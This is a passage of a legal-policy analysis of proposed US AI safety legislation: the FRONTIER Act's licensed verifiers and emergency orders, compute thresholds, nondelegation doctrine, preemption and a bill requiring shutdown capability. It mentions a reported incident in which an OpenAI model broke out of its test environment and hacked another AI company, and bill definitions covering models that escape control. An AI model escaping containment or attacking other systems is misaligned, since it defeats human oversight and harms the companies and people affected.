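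The REINS Act, a bill Republicans have long promoted, would apply a similar idea to all major federal rules by requiring Congress to approve them before they take effect. Under *Chadha*, both houses have to pass that approval and send it to the president, like any other law. A threshold approved this way would be very hard to attack under the major questions doctrine, because Congress itself would have chosen it.

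Officials would still have some leverage. They could request anything "necessary to carry out the program", and the bill doesn't say when a developer has done enough. Suppose a developer hands over its model, and the department then demands all the training data. If the developer refuses for 60 days because it thinks the demand goes too far, it risks at least $60 million in fines and cannot release the model in the meantime. A judge would eventually decide whether the data was necessary, but a secretary who wanted to delay a company could keep requesting more. The fine has a minimum but no maximum, so it could be too harsh for a trivial violation and unpredictable for a serious one.

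### Private verifiers make the technical judgments

Ball designed his voluntary system of private certifiers around Friedrich Hayek's distinction between rules that establish a process and rules that pursue a particular goal. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation traces the idea of competing private regulators to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

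The Great American AI Act draft would require large developers to undergo private review. CAISI would license the reviewers, called "independent verification organizations," and receive $100 million a year for three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Bullock (2026) explained in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft would move CAISI out of NIST and give it broad power to make rules.

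The FRONTIER Act gives that job to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Its requirements increase with a developer's size:

- Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework and follow it. An outside auditor would check its compliance every year.
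- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions were good enough, including for models used only internally.

Suppose a verifier finds that a very large developer does too little to stop criminals from using its model for cyberattacks, and recommends checking customers' identities. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do. It answers that it will do nothing, because the checks would drive customers away. The verifier then has seven days to give its opinion of that answer. By the 30th day, the developer must send the opinion to the under secretary and publish the verifier's original report, with some redactions.

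After that, the developer may be able to ignore the recommendation. The bill fines developers for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or submit reports, but it has no express fine for rejecting the verifier's advice. Bullock found the same gap in the earlier draft. He wanted Congress to write a clear enforcement power because courts have become skeptical of agencies that read general rulemaking powers broadly.

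The under secretary might try to fill the gap with a clause about rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". A court would probably apply that clause only to verifiers, because it appears in a list of rules for licensing them and developers don't hold licenses. The under secretary would do better to use the power to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A rule could require every framework to include a promise to adopt the verifier's corrections, and a developer that broke its own framework could owe up to $1 million a day. The developer would reply that Congress left the decision to release a model to the company. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would have to choose the better reading of the statute.

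### Where the discretion goes

The verifiers would have a great deal to decide. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to produce $200 billion in benefits but has a one in 1,000 chance of helping someone kill a million people, which averages out to 1,000 deaths. At $10 million per life, roughly the value federal agencies use, the expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes easily. A verifier who gave extra weight to enormous disasters might fail it, and the bill does not settle which method is right.

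This is close to the test Gary Marcus proposed in 2023, so the same objection about undiscovered uses applies. Competing verifiers may make better estimates than a single agency. But how much risk the country should accept is a political question, and voters have even less control over a private verifier than over an agency official.

Officials would also control the verifiers. Before licensing one, the under secretary would have to find that every part of its plan was adequate. The license rules would have to provide for revocation if a verifier's methods become obsolete or, in most cases, if models it approved turn out to be unacceptably dangerous. An administration that wanted to hurt an AI company could therefore threaten the company's verifier, which could lose its whole business if it lost its license. The under secretary could also order extra assessments at any time.

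King expects competition to reward good verifiers, because no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, but he says developers will also avoid verifiers that charge more. Bullock, discussing an Illinois law under which AI companies pay their own auditors, expects this kind of competition to lower standards, as auditors win customers by causing them the least trouble. He thinks federal rules on conflicts of interest and licensing could prevent this. They may, but they would also give officials more to decide, so Congress cannot fully avoid both capture and official discretion by relying on private experts.

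The bill removes another possible check on careless verifiers by making them immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries that result from willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

### The rule against delegating public power to private bodies

Congress may not let private parties regulate others without government control. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with a majority of miners, set working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected that companies could use this power against their competitors. Congress then passed a law under which boards of coal producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change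 them. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) and applied the same principle to the telephone fund in 2025.

Lower courts have disagreed about how much control the government must keep over a private regulator. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write and enforce safety rules for horse racing. A federal appeals court ruled against the law because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules, so Congress gave the commission that power. Two other appeals courts accepted the revised law, but the first still objected to the authority's power to investigate and sue people. In 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to reconsider the dispute in light of the telephone fund case.

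The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would almost certainly satisfy the rule. A verifier can give its opinion and refer a violation to the attorney general, but it cannot fine a developer or stop a release. The secretary of commerce decides whether to issue an emergency order. A verifier must also be independent of the AI industry, so it should not be judging its competitors.

The arrangement is constitutionally safe largely because the verifiers have so little power. If Congress closed the gap that Bullock found by requiring developers to obey their verifiers, a private company could order another to withdraw a product worth billions of dollars. The developer would have a serious constitutional claim if no official could review the order, although the government would point out that Commerce had approved the verifier's methods and that the developer had chosen the verifier.

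Congress could fix this by letting the developer appeal to the under secretary, who would examine the evidence and make the final decision. That would probably satisfy the courts, but a government official would then decide whether a particular model was safe enough, which the sponsors had used private verifiers partly to avoid.

### The government may intervene only on stated grounds

The FRONTIER Act lets developers release a model without permission, but the secretary of commerce can suspend or restrict one that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident counts only if the model helped with certain weapons, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

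The secretary can begin with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. It can then request a hearing, where the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after making new findings. A federal court in Washington can set a final order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

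These rules would have helped Anthropic in June 2026, because the government would have had to explain the danger and describe any available fix. But until there is a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges. Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days. Under the bill, a secretary could keep a model offline for more than twice as long on weak evidence, then let the order lapse without ever having to defend that evidence to a judge. The secretary could not, however, issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

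The word "imminent" may also limit the secretary less than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of harm. Read literally, this could cover a model with a small chance today of causing a disaster in five years. A judge would probably resist a reading that made "imminent" meaningless. Congress could prevent the argument by requiring evidence that the harm itself was likely to happen soon.

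Another clause deals with the older powers that Commerce used against Anthropic. It would bar any official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model in any other way because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might still use export controls and say it was worried about foreign spies. The clause covers actions taken "in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, so the developer could challenge that explanation but would have to prove the government's real reason.

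The shutdown bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran leaves officials more to define. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that they introduced it on July 23, days after news that an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and hacked another AI company. Developers would need a way to shut down their most powerful models or face fines of up to $2 million a day. In certain emergencies, including loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and developers that refused could be fined up to $20 million a day.

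The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of the same department, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. Congress would name the general danger, but the department would define the details and issue the orders, so a narrow list of emergencies would limit officials much less than if Congress had defined the details itself.

The Senate draft may give the government wider power. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report on talks among Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Under the draft, developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing.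 As of September 14, the senators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

A power to block differs from licensing if companies may release their models unless officials act, because official delay then no longer keeps a model off the market. This answers much of the objection that officials are too cautious, since they would have to act and give reasons to stop a release. People who fear a catastrophe will dislike this arrangement for the same reason. If the agency lacks the staff to test a model before its release, nobody in government will have checked it, and an order issued after a company publishes the weights cannot recall them.

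### Too intrusive for some critics and too weak for others

The White House's March 2026 framework advised Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. The FRONTIER Act would use an existing department, but a new under secretary there would write most of the rules. A critical post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions establishes the position. That line has the secretary of commerce appoint the under secretary, so the Senate would not vote on the person who decides what counts as an adequate safety framework. Critics who want elected officials to make such choices have good reason to object.

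Other opponents object to federal control over the states. According to King, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the Great American AI Act's preemption provision, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act overrides a narrower group of laws, mainly on disclosure, audits and incident reports, but the override has no end date. Its sponsors say it also limits the burden on companies. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin said the bill focused on a "handful of companies" and left startups alone.

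Safety advocates worry more about what developers could still do. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, welcomed some changes in the FRONTIER Act. But he objected in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that AI companies would themselves weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a dangerous model, despite their strong incentive to release it.

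Carson also expected the market for verifiers to take years to develop, while the limits on state laws would apply immediately. The bill gives the under secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers then have a year after the first suitable verifier is licensed to hire one. Even if officials met their deadline and issued a license the same day, a developer could wait about 18 months after the bill became law.

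Some supporters of strong oversight still prefer the FRONTIER Act to the alternatives. Bullock called the Great American AI Act harmful overall because of its broad preemption, but King quotes him as calling the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promoted the verifier model, also welcomed it. Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal.

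### An outdated threshold, a deadlocked Congress or an expired program

A fixed compute threshold can become both too broad and too narrow. As chips get cheaper, smaller companies will train models above 10^26 operations, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no revenue test to exempt them. As algorithms improve, by about 400 percent a year according to Ball's 2025 paper, the threshold will also miss dangerous models that need less computation.

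The FRONTIER Act solves only the first problem, because the under secretary may raise the threshold but not lower it. This protects small companies from a sudden expansion of the law, but if a much smaller model became dangerous, the under secretary could not bring it under the act, and the secretary could not issue an emergency order against it.

King would let the threshold move in either direction, which would give officials more discretion. He would also cover models that score high on tests of dangerous abilities. He noticed a gap in the size categories, which require a developer to meet both a revenue test and a spending test. A laboratory that spent $12 billion on research without selling anything would be neither large nor very large, so it would not need an auditor or a verifier. King would count a developer as very large if it met either test. Congress could make that change without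 giving officials more discretion.

Requiring Congress to approve each change protects companies from an ambitious agency, but during a deadlock the old threshold stays in force however much the technology has changed. Congress could instead let the agency lower the threshold immediately for six months, after which the change would expire unless Congress approved it. Companies could then be regulated for up to six months without a vote in Congress. The statute would also need to stop the agency from repeatedly renewing the same change, much as the FRONTIER Act does for provisional orders.

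An expiration date requires those who want to keep a power to pass a new law, which helps with Justice Gorsuch's worry that presidents will veto the repeal of a power. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the testing program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it, so a president who wants to keep it needs Congress's help. But either house can also end a useful program by doing nothing. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks had support from both parties, but it still lapsed for about six weeks during the government shutdown in the fall of 2025.

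The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also has a drafting problem. The program expires after seven years, but the ban on releasing a model without taking part in it has no end date. Read literally, the ban would then stop every release, because nobody can take part in a program that no longer exists. A court would probably decide that the ban had ended with the program, and developers would then have no federal testing duty under the act.

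When a program expires, all of its protection ends at once, but everyone knows the date in advance and can lobby for renewal. An outdated threshold is easier to miss, because the agency keeps testing the models above it while more dangerous ones may be below it. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to review the thresholds at least every two years, but only to decide whether to raise them. Congress could also require them to report which smaller models had become dangerous, so that lawmakers would at least know when the law needed changing.
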